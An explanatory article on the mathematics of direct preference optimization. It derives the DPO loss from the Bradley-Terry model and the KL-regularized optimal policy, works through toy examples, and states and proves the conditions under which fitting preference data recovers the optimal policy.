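# Recovering an optimal policy from preference data: the conditions behind direct preference optimization

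## What it means to learn an optimal policy from comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's preferences. For each comparison in the data, a person reads a prompt and two responses to it and marks the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses the same data in a longer procedure. The mathematical justification is that, under certain assumptions, the model that best fits the comparisons is also the best model by the standard that RLHF sets.

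### Policies, rewards and a small example

A policy is a rule that gives, for each prompt x, a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. A language model is a policy that writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model produces it 18% of the time.

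Training starts from a model that already answers questions passably, and a fixed copy of that model serves as the reference policy, π_ref. The theory assumes that people's choices reflect a true reward r*(x,y), an unobserved number that measures how good response y is as an answer to prompt x.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy, which is the starting model, gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it produces the worst response most often. Training should shift probability towards C, and the rest of the theory concerns how large that shift should be.

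### Why people compare responses and do not score them

Asking people for comparisons avoids the need for a rating scale. If people instead rated rewards directly, say from 1 to 10, one person might give a 7 where another gives a 5, and the same person might grow stricter over an afternoon.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, measured the difference between comparing items and giving them numbers in seven crowdsourced tasks, including judging the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the pitch of piano notes. They randomly assigned 100 workers per task to one method or the other, then converted the numbers into comparisons so that the two sets of answers could be compared directly. The workers who compared items made fewer errors in six of the seven tasks (6% against 17% for the circles, 20% against 29% for the notes) and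 finished sooner in all seven. The exception was rating advertising tag-lines, where their error rate was 44%, against 42% for the workers who gave numbers. That task had no right answers, so "error" there means disagreement between workers.

Later studies reached similar conclusions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human judgments of one- to two-second video clips. They found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) describes a study in which eight participants were faster and more consistent when comparing than when rating. None of these studies had people judge the long written answers that language models now produce, so it is a reasonable inference,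 but still an inference, that the findings apply to them.

Comparisons can show that one response to a prompt is better than another without showing whether either is good. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. The experts agreed more on the rankings from comparisons (0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on those from ratings (0.697), but the comparisons alone could not place a painting on an absolute scale.

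### From rewards to preferences: the Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices back to rewards, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry. It sets the probability that a person prefers y to y' at

P(y over y' | x) = σ(r*(x,y) − r*(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero, so two responses with equal reward are each preferred half the time, and it approaches 1 as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

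In the toy case, B has one more unit of reward than A, and C has one more than B, so people prefer B to A, and C to B, with probability σ(1) = 0.731. C has two more units than A, so people prefer C to A with probability σ(2) = 0.881.

The inverse of the logistic function turns a probability into log-odds. If p is the probability that a person prefers one response to another, the preference log-odds are log(p/(1−p)), with natural logarithms here and throughout. For p = 0.731, they are log(0.731/0.269), or 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preference log-odds equal the difference in reward, so they add up along a chain of comparisons. If the log-odds are 1 for B over A and 1 for C over B, they are 2 for C over A. The model then predicts that C beats A 88.1% of the time, even if no one has compared the two directly. This is an idealization of human choice, and other curves are possible.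 Shah and colleagues also treat the Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve.

The formula depends only on differences in reward. Rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would produce the same choice probabilities as 0, 1 and 2, so we could not distinguish them from any number of comparisons.

The standard way to estimate the differences in reward is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. Suppose 1,000 people compare A and B, and 731 of them pick B. Let d be B's reward minus A's. The probability of these choices is σ(d)^731 × (1 − σ(d))^269, and its logarithm is about −693 at d = 0, −582 at d = 1 and −665 at d = 2. The peak is almost exactly at d = 1, the true value. Each label records only which response won, but given enough labels, maximum likelihood recovers the strength of the preference from how often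 each response won.

### Two-stage RLHF

Lambert (2025), in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect comparisons of its responses and fit a separate reward model to them, usually by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The last two steps are the stages of "two-stage RLHF". Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that the reinforcement learning stage is the more demanding one, because the model must repeatedly generate new responses and developers must tune several sensitive settings. DPO keeps the data and the Bradley-Terry assumption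 but merges the two stages into one fit by writing the reward in terms of the policy.

### The penalized objective and its solution

The reinforcement learning step in RLHF maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting away from π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is only reliable on responses like those it was trained on, and a policy trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

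The measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

It is zero when the two policies agree on every response and positive otherwise. In the toy case a policy that always answers C has a divergence of log(1/0.2), about 1.609. For each prompt, the objective is expected reward minus β times this quantity:

J(π) = E_(y∼π)[r*(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

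The penalty strength β is a positive number that the developer chooses. In practice the reward in this formula is the reward model's estimate. With the true reward in its place, the policy that maximizes J is the regularized optimum, π*, and it has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r*(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r*(x,y)/β).

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by an amount that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then divided by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1.

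The proof is short. Rearranging the formula for π* gives r*(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Put this into J. The π_ref terms cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximizer, and the maximum of J is β log Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues prove the result in essentially this way. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, stresses that the argument needs no calculus, only the fact that a KL divergence cannot be negative. The one condition is that Z(x) be finite, which holds whenever there are finitely many responses or the rewards have an upper bound. The formula is much older than language models. Dymetman traces the exponential form through statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that language model researchers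 largely rediscovered it.

With β = 1, the toy case works out as follows.

| Response | True reward | π_ref | exp(reward) | π_ref × exp(reward) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 |

The fifth column sums to Z = 2.793, and dividing by Z gives the last column. C is now the most likely response, but A still has a probability of 18%. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a form of Bayesian updating, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On that interpretation, A keeps this much probability because the prior strongly favoured it and the evidence against it was only moderate.

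### Three things that "optimal policy" can mean

In the recovery result behind DPO, "optimal policy" means the regularized optimum π*, which is optimal for a particular reward, reference policy and β. Changing any of these can change π*. At β = 10 the penalty dominates, and the probabilities in the toy example are 0.465, 0.308 and 0.227, very close to the reference.

Without the penalty, the optimal policy would be the one that maximizes expected reward. In the toy case that policy always answers C and has an expected reward of 2, against 1.350 for π*. Under the penalized objective with β = 1, however, its value is 2 − 1.609 = 0.391, which is lower than both the 0.700 of the reference policy and the 1.027 of π*. The two notions of optimality agree only in the limit as β shrinks towards zero, where π* concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those that the reference policy can produce,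 according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory. A response with a reference probability of exactly zero keeps a probability of zero under π*, however high its reward.

In the remaining sense, an optimal policy is the best one that a model can represent. The formula for π* assumes that each response's probability can be set independently, except that the probabilities must sum to 1. Gopalan and colleagues call this the tabular case and observe that real language models are far from it, because they have vastly fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompts and responses. Adjusting a parameter to change one probability changes many others. The best policy in a model's policy family, the set of policies it can represent, therefore need not be π*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the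 identity J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*) in its proof of the closed form. By this identity, the policy in the family that maximizes J is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*).

Suppose the toy model can raise or lower the probability of C but cannot distinguish A from B, so their probabilities stay in the reference ratio of 5 to 3. At β = 1, its best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.275, 0.165 and 0.559. The value of this policy is 0.971, close to the unrestricted optimum of 1.027. But people prefer B to A nearly three times out of four, and the policy produces A more often than B.

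### The question of recovery

The developer already has π_ref and β, so the only unknown in the formula for π* is the true reward. Comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, but this constant doesn't affect π*, because adding the same c to every reward multiplies each term and Z(x) by exp(c/β). In the toy case, the exact preference probabilities 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881 are therefore enough to calculate the differences in reward, and the formula then gives π* probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

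A real developer has only a limited number of labels, covering a few of the enormous number of possible response pairs, from people whose choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The developer's model can represent only some policies, and training stops after a finite number of steps. When does a model fitted only to comparison labels reach π*?

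## Writing the likelihood of preferences in terms of the policy

A developer who knew the true rewards could calculate π* from its formula. In practice, developers have comparisons instead, so Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula to express the unknown reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of each preference in terms of the policy, so a developer can fit a policy to the comparisons without first estimating rewards.

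### The derivation

The derivation starts from the closed form for π*. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives the same equation as in the proof that π* is optimal,

r*(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

So the reward of a response is the sum of two terms. One depends on how much more often π* produces the response than π_ref does, and the other is the same for every response to the prompt. In the toy example with β = 1, π* produces C with probability 0.529, and π_ref produces it with probability 0.2. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 0.973 and log Z is 1.027, which add up to C's true reward of 2.

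Z(x) is the difficult part, because it is a sum over every possible response. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and no computer can add up that many terms. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

P(y over y' | x) = σ( β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π*(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)) ).

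For C against A, the difference is 0.973 − (−1.027) = 2, and σ(2) = 0.881, as before. Rafailov and colleagues show that Z(x) also cancels under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from choices between two responses to rankings of several.

This equation is exact, but it describes π*, which nobody has. The next step is to put a trainable model π_θ in its place, where θ stands for the model's parameters. The equation then gives the preference probabilities that π_θ implies, and the developer can choose θ by maximum likelihood. Writing y_w for the winner of a comparison and y_l for the loser, the quantity to minimize is the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the data:

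L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ].

This is the DPO loss. Here r_θ(x,y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward of the policy π_θ, and it takes the place of the reward model in two-stage RLHF. Computing the loss for each comparison requires only four log-probabilities, those of the two responses under π_θ and π_ref.

Training normally starts with π_θ equal to π_ref. All the implicit rewards are then zero, the model predicts a 50% chance for each side of every comparison, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. For a comparison between A and C, a policy equal to π* has a loss of 0.127 if C wins and 2.127 if A wins.

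### Where the assumptions enter

Up to the last step, the derivation relies on the Bradley-Terry model and the closed form for π*. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the closed form requires optimization over the whole space of policies. Most of the difficulties arise in the last step, which replaces π* with π_θ. This step is easy to overlook because it involves no algebra. The equation holds for π*, but the derivation does not guarantee that the θ with the lowest loss will make π_θ equal to π*. That depends on the conditions already raised about people's choices, the data, the model and the training.

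*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states two of these conditions explicitly. Its derivation assumes that π_θ can be an arbitrary function, and it calls the equivalence exact if the preference data follow the Bradley-Terry model.

A developer can minimize the loss even when the assumptions are false. In *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026) used DPO to build models that reflect the average attitudes of different countries. They wrote pairs of responses to 658 scenarios and labelled the winners by a fixed rule based on whether a country's score for a trait such as trust was positive or negative in an international survey. The fitted models reproduced the labels well. But the rule involved no randomness, and under the Bradley-Terry model a response that always wins must have an infinitely higher reward. So there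 was no finite true reward for the method to recover, and therefore no π* of the usual kind. The three researchers acknowledge this and treat the likelihood only as a fitting criterion.

The algebra does not require π* to give the preferred response a higher probability than the other one, although Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the derivation also hides this assumption. At β = 10 in the toy example, π* gives A a probability of 0.465 and C only 0.227, although people prefer C to A 88.1% of the time. The substitution still works, since 10 log(0.227/0.2) − 10 log(0.465/0.5) is 2 up to rounding, and σ(2) = 0.881. Their observation matters instead for whether π* is a policy worth having.

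### What the likelihood is conditional on

The DPO loss is a conditional likelihood that measures how probable the observed winner is, given the prompt and the two responses the person saw, not how probable the responses themselves are. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction clear by writing out both probability distributions. The preference probability is normalized over the two responses compared, while the policy is normalized over every possible response.

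Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses the likelihood of responses rather than of preferences. A developer could discard the losing responses and train the model to make the winners as probable as possible by minimizing −log π_θ(y_w|x). Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this produces a policy that matches the distribution of winners in the data, and that distribution depends on which pairs people saw.

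In the toy example, suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from π_ref, and counts a response as the winner when both draws are the same. Fine-tuning on the winners then leads to probabilities of 0.355, 0.342 and 0.304 for A, B and C. A, the worst response, is still the most common because it was in so many of the pairs. If the developer instead shows people each of the three possible pairs equally often, the same preferences produce winners in proportions of 0.129, 0.333 and 0.537. The probability that C beats A when the two are compared is 0.881 in both data sets, and the DPO loss is built from such probabilities.

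Rafailov and colleagues used several methods, including fine-tuning on the preferred summaries, to train the same 6-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. They had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time, and those from two-stage RLHF won 57% at best. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries did not significantly improve on the starting model. This fits the theory, but the result comes from a single task with an AI judge, which they checked against human raters on only a few of the comparisons.

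The two losses also push the model in different ways. A gradient step on the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, weighted by β times the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong outcome, so a model that already predicts the result confidently hardly changes. Once the model predicts that C beats A 88.1% of the time, the many small pushes from C's wins balance the few large ones from A's.

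Rafailov and colleagues also tested unlikelihood training, a cruder method that raises the probability of winners and lowers that of losers without this weighting. On the summarization task, it produced text that repeated one word over and over. They attribute this to the method lowering the losers' probabilities without limit.

### Z(x) as a nuisance quantity

Z(x) is what statisticians call a nuisance parameter, an unknown quantity that affects the data but is of no interest in itself. One standard way to remove a nuisance parameter is to condition on part of the data.

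Avalos, Pouyes and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies*, work with an example about prescription drugs and road crashes. Researchers take drivers who had a crash and compare the medicines each one took just before it with those the same driver took in an earlier period. Drivers differ greatly in how likely they are to crash, for reasons that no one can fully measure. So suppose that the log-odds of a crash in a given period are α + bu, where α is the driver's own baseline, u is 1 if the driver took the medicine and 0 if not, and b is the effect of the medicine. Given that a driver crashed in exactly one of two periods, the probability that it was period 1 is

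e^(α + bu₁) / (e^(α + bu₁) + e^(α + bu₂)) = σ(bu₁ − bu₂).

The baseline α drops out, leaving a logistic regression on differences with no constant term, which is the form of the DPO loss. The prompt corresponds to the driver, β log Z(x) to the baseline, and the implicit reward to bu.

The obvious alternative, estimating a separate baseline for every driver, gives wrong answers because each new driver adds an unknown and the baseline estimates never converge. With pairs like these, the estimated odds ratio tends to the square of the correct one, so a medicine that doubles the odds of a crash would appear to quadruple them. According to *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects* (Dano, Honoré and Weidner, 2025), Rasch introduced the conditional method for educational tests in 1960, and Chamberlain adapted it to economics in 1980.

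The parallel is limited because a driver's baseline could be any number, whereas the rewards and the reference policy determine Z(x). Also, the conditioning in preference data happens when the data are collected, since each person sees two responses and must choose one.

Without pairs, the prompt's term does not cancel. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) uses ratings of single responses, so its training procedure has to learn that term explicitly. *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) describes a similar difficulty in another branch of machine learning. One common method fits probability models by training them to tell real data from random noise one item at a time. It fails to converge to the right answer when each context has its own normalizing total, but a version that ranks the real item against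 noise from the same context does converge.

Cancellation also discards information about the absolute size of the response probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same factor leaves the DPO loss unchanged. A comparison therefore constrains only the ratio of the two probabilities.

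### Rewards that lead to the same policy

Comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, so Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions r and r' equivalent if r(x,y) − r'(x,y) = f(x) for some function f of the prompt alone. They prove in two lemmas the facts noted earlier, that equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities and have the same regularized optimum. Any reward function equivalent to the true one is therefore enough to find π*.

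Their Theorem 1 identifies one such function. Under "mild assumptions", every class of equivalent rewards contains a member of the form

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

for some policy π. For the proof, take any reward in the class and subtract β log Z(x) from it. This quantity depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the class, and by the rearranged closed form it equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π is the optimal policy for the reward.

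In the toy example with β = 1, the theorem works out as follows.

| | True reward | True reward + 10 | Member of the form β log(π/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | −1.027 |
| B | 1 | 11 | −0.027 |
| C | 2 | 12 | 0.973 |
| log Z | 1.027 | 11.027 | 0 |

Subtracting log Z from either of the first two columns gives the third. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each class has only one member of this form. If there were two, their policies would differ by a factor exp(f(x)/β) on every response, and since each policy's probabilities sum to 1, that factor must be 1. The member of this form is the one for which Z(x) = 1.

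In the appendix, the mild assumptions are β > 0 and π_ref(y|x) > 0 for all prompts and responses. Without the second, π* would not depend on the rewards of responses that π_ref never produces. The proof also relies on the closed form, which the appendix derives for "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning that any policy is allowed.

Given that last condition, "for some model π" in the theorem means for some assignment of probabilities to responses, out of all possible assignments, rather than for some setting of a particular neural network's parameters. Rafailov and colleagues say that writing the reward this way does not constrain which rewards can be learned, which is true if π can be any policy. For a network with a fixed number of parameters, Gopalan and colleagues show that the implicit rewards form a much smaller set than the set of all rewards. For example, the toy model that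 cannot distinguish A from B always keeps them in the reference ratio of 5 to 3, so its implicit rewards for A and B are always equal. It therefore predicts that people choose B over A half the time, when they actually do so 73.1% of the time.

Oi and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for models that write one token at a time, as language models do. The theorem still requires only that some such model exists. Any probability distribution over texts can be split token by token, so the restriction on these models comes from their limited number of parameters, not from writing one token at a time.

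The policy that represents a given class also depends on the reference. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that every class also has a member of the form β log p(y|x), with no reference policy. For the toy rewards, p would be 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, quite different from π*. Both policies account perfectly for the same preferences. The KL penalty determines the choice between them, and the comparisons contain no information about that penalty.

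### From preference probabilities back to the policy

The toy example can now run backwards, from what people choose to the optimal policy. Suppose the developer knows that people prefer B to A with probability 0.731 and C to A with probability 0.881, and also knows π_ref and β = 1. The preference log-odds are 1 and 2. By the equation for preference probabilities, the log-odds of B over A equal

log(π*(B)/0.3) − log(π*(A)/0.5) = 1,

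so π*(B)/π*(A) = (0.3/0.5) × e = 1.631. In the same way, π*(C)/π*(A) = (0.2/0.5) × e² = 2.956.

The probabilities must sum to 1, so π*(A) = 1/(1 + 1.631 + 2.956) = 1/5.587 = 0.179. Multiplying by the two ratios gives π*(B) = 0.292 and π*(C) = 0.529. This calculation uses neither the rewards nor Z. It also doesn't use the preference between B and C, because the Bradley-Terry model determines it from the other two preferences. The ratio of C to B must be 2.956/1.631 = 1.812, which corresponds to log-odds of 1 for preferring C to B.

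The last step required a sum over all the responses, which is easy with three responses and impossible with 10^470. A language model's probabilities add up to 1 by construction, token by token, so DPO can adjust the ratios between responses during training without computing that sum.

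## The recovery theorem and the assumptions it needs

The hand calculation started from exact preference probabilities and solved for π*. In DPO, the developer instead adjusts the parameters θ to minimize the loss, so the question is when the policy with the smallest loss is π*.

### The theorem

For each prompt, take the responses that π_ref can produce. Assume that there are finitely many of them, and that every policy in the family gives each of them a positive probability and gives no probability to anything else. Language models with a length limit meet this condition, because they give every possible next token a probability above zero. Now suppose that:

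1. When people compare y with y' as answers to prompt x, they choose y with probability σ(r*(x,y) − r*(x,y')), as in the Bradley-Terry model.
2. The DPO loss uses the same π_ref and β as the objective that defines π*.
3. The policy family contains π* (realizability).
4. For every prompt in the data, a chain of comparisons links any two responses. If the data compare B with A and C with B, for example, then they link C to A.
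5. The developer minimizes the population loss, which is the average loss over the whole distribution of prompts, pairs and labels, as if data were unlimited.
6. Training returns a global minimizer, meaning that no other parameters have a lower loss.

Then π_θ(y|x) = π*(y|x) for every response y and every prompt x in the data.

### Splitting the loss into two parts

The proof begins with a single prompt and a single pair of responses. Let p be the probability that people prefer y to y', and let q be the probability that the policy implies, σ(r_θ(x,y) − r_θ(x,y')). A fraction p of the labels favour y and cost −log q each. The rest cost −log(1−q). The average loss on this pair is therefore

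−p log q − (1−p) log(1−q) = H(p) + kl(p ‖ q),

where H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) and kl(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)).

H(p) is the entropy of the label, a measure of how unpredictable people's choice is, and no policy can change it. The second term is the KL divergence between the true and the modelled label probabilities. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Averaging over all the pairs, with w for the share of comparisons that involve a given prompt and pair, gives

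L(θ) = C + Σ w · kl(p ‖ q),

where C does not depend on θ. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this for Bradley-Terry models in general. Gopalan and colleagues prove the same result for DPO, using the number of times each pair occurs as the weight.

In the toy example, suppose the data contain the three possible pairs equally often. The table compares three policies.

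| Policy (A, B, C) | B over A | C over B | C over A | Average kl | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.1832 | 0.6931 |
| (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) | 0.819 | 0.803 | 0.949 | 0.0246 | 0.5345 |
| π* (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.5099 |

The constant C is 0.5099, and even a perfect policy's loss cannot go below it, because people do not always choose the same way. The policy in the middle row produces the best response more often than π* does, but its loss is higher because it implies that people choose response C over response A 94.9% of the time, when they actually do so 88.1% of the time.

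The divergences in this formula are between label probabilities, whereas the penalized objective that defines π* equals a constant minus β KL(π ‖ π*), where the divergence is between policies. Both objectives reach their optimum at π*, so this difference doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that π* is in the family. When π* is outside the family, the two objectives can favour different policies.

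The formula also limits the error in the preference probabilities when the loss is nearly minimal. Pinsker's inequality gives kl(p ‖ q) ≥ 2(p − q)², so if the loss is within ε of C, the average squared error in these probabilities is at most ε/2. For the middle row, this bounds the root-mean-square error at 11 percentage points, and the actual figure is about 8.

### From the smallest loss to the optimal policy

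The first two assumptions imply that π* reproduces people's preference probabilities exactly, as the derivation of DPO showed. The third implies that some parameters θ* produce π*. Every KL term is zero at θ*, so the loss there is C. No KL term can be negative, so C is the smallest possible loss.

Now take any global minimizer, which may or may not be θ*. Its loss is also C, so the weighted sum of its kl terms is zero. A sum of terms that cannot be negative is zero only if each of them is, so q = p for every pair in the data. The logistic function is strictly increasing, which means that equal probabilities require equal differences in reward:

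r_θ(x,y) − r_θ(x,y') = r*(x,y) − r*(x,y').

This holds only for pairs of responses that people compared directly. The fourth assumption extends it to all other pairs. If a chain of comparisons connects y to y' through other responses, adding the differences along the chain gives the difference between y and y'. The implicit reward and the true reward therefore differ by the same amount for every response to a prompt, so r_θ(x,y) = r*(x,y) + f(x) for some f(x).

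The implicit rewards of π_θ and π* are both equivalent to r*. Rafailov and colleagues proved that each class of equivalent rewards contains the implicit reward of only one policy, so π_θ equals π*, which completes the proof.

Conversely, if the first five assumptions hold and π_θ equals π*, then the loss is C and θ is a global minimizer.

### Many parameters, one policy

By the theorem, the comparisons identify the policy π*, in the statistical sense that unlimited data would be enough to determine it. They generally do not identify the parameters θ.

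Suppose the toy model has one parameter for each response and produces y with probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(θ_y). With β = 1, the parameters (0, 1, 2) give π*, and so do (10, 11, 12), just as adding a constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged. Neural networks have many more ways to represent the same policy with different parameters. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but leaves every output the same. Two training runs can therefore end at very different parameters and both recover π*.

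This is harmless on every prompt in the data, since the theorem guarantees that the policies agree there. On other prompts, two global minimizers can behave differently, because the loss has no term for prompts that never occur.

### The frequency of each pair

When all the assumptions hold, the weights w don't affect the result. They multiply terms that are all zero at π*, so changing them can't move the minimum, as long as the pairs with positive weight still link all the responses.

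Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair from π_ref instead of showing the three pairs equally often. In the toy example, 38% of the pairs then contain the same response twice. These pairs add log 2 to the loss whatever the policy is, so they carry no information. Another 30% of the pairs compare A with B, 20% compare A with C, and 12% compare B with C. The minimum loss rises from 0.510 to 0.581, but π* still attains it. By contrast, fine-tuning on the winners gave very different policies for these two ways of choosing pairs.

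The weights matter again when an assumption fails. Gopalan and colleagues show that if π* is outside the family, the policy DPO finds generally depends on how often each pair occurs. With limited data, the weights also affect how accurate the fit is. Pukdee and colleagues kept the true reward fixed and varied the losing responses from mostly poor to mostly good. At either extreme, the comparisons linked the responses only weakly, and the fitted models ranked them less accurately.

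### How the literature states the result

Rafailov and colleagues do not state the recovery theorem. They remark that DPO amounts to fitting a Bradley-Terry model in a different form, and so inherits properties such as consistency "under suitable assumption of the preference data distribution". An estimation method is consistent if its result converges to the truth as the data grow. For the conditions, they cite a 2022 paper by Bong and Rinaldo on the Bradley-Terry model. They also say that writing the reward in terms of the policy allows exact recovery of the optimal policy, but their Theorem 1 shows only that a suitable policy exists, not that minimizing the loss over a particular family of policies will find it.

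The closest published statement is Proposition 1 of *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). It assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, and shows that if the family of reward models contains r* and the policy family contains π*, two-stage RLHF and DPO both reach the highest possible value of the penalized objective. Only π* has that value, so both methods return π*.

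The proof is short. RLHF learns r* exactly in its first stage and then maximizes the right objective in its second. For DPO, Shi and colleagues observe that π* minimizes the loss and conclude that DPO returns it. That conclusion also requires π* to be the only minimizer, and this part of the proof depends on chains of comparisons. The requirement holds in their setting because they draw both responses from π_ref, so any two responses that π_ref can produce will sometimes be compared. With preference data from another source, a developer would have to check that the minimizer is unique.

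Shi and colleagues also prove that DPO does not need the assumption about reward models. If the policy family contains π* but the reward family does not contain r*, DPO still returns π*, while two-stage RLHF can do worse. In their example, two responses are equally good and a third is worse, but the reward model can only give the third the average of the other two scores.

With rewards of 2, 2 and 0 for three responses, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the best fit for this reward model gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy at one third each. DPO with an unrestricted policy family finds π*, which gives them probabilities of 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The example depends on a reward model that is more limited than the policy. Shi and colleagues point out that developers have often used reward models smaller than their policies, but also argue that a policy has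 a harder function to learn than a reward model of the same size.

Other statements of the result leave some of the conditions implicit. One corollary in Pukdee and colleagues concludes that the minimizer reproduces the true preference probabilities whenever those probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry model. Its proof also assumes that the fitted family contains the right scores, but a Bradley-Terry model can exist outside that family. Their next corollary includes the missing condition. Both corollaries cover only pairs that occur in the data, so recovering a policy still requires the last two steps of the recovery theorem's proof.

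Gopalan and colleagues define realizability as r* being equal to the implicit reward of some policy. Taken literally, this is too strict. Implicit rewards always have Z(x) = 1, so no policy has exactly the toy rewards 0, 1 and 2 as its implicit rewards, yet DPO still recovers π*. The policy family only needs to contain π*, whose implicit reward is equivalent to r*.

### Checks where the true reward is known

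Researchers can't test the theorem directly on human preferences, because people's true rewards are unknown, but they can test it on rewards they choose themselves. Pukdee and colleagues generated comparisons from an artificial reward function using the Bradley-Terry model, then fitted a reward model, rather than a policy, with the same kind of loss as direct preference optimization. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.9 with 32,768, as one would expect if the fit converges to the truth. With 131,072 comparisons it was still 2.8. Four times as much data should roughly halve the error due to sampling, so most of the remaining error probably has another cause, perhaps imperfect training.

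In a larger experiment with a known reward, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone and treated a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward. At every level of divergence from the reference policy, DPO achieved the highest reward of all the methods they tried, including reinforcement learning with direct access to the classifier's scores.

This is good evidence that DPO works well in practice, but it does not test the theorem. The review with the higher score always won the comparison, so the labels did not follow the Bradley-Terry model with that score as the reward. Reinforcement learning on the true reward maximizes the same objective that defines π*, so in principle no method can beat it, and DPO's advantage must come from how hard it is to do reinforcement learning well.

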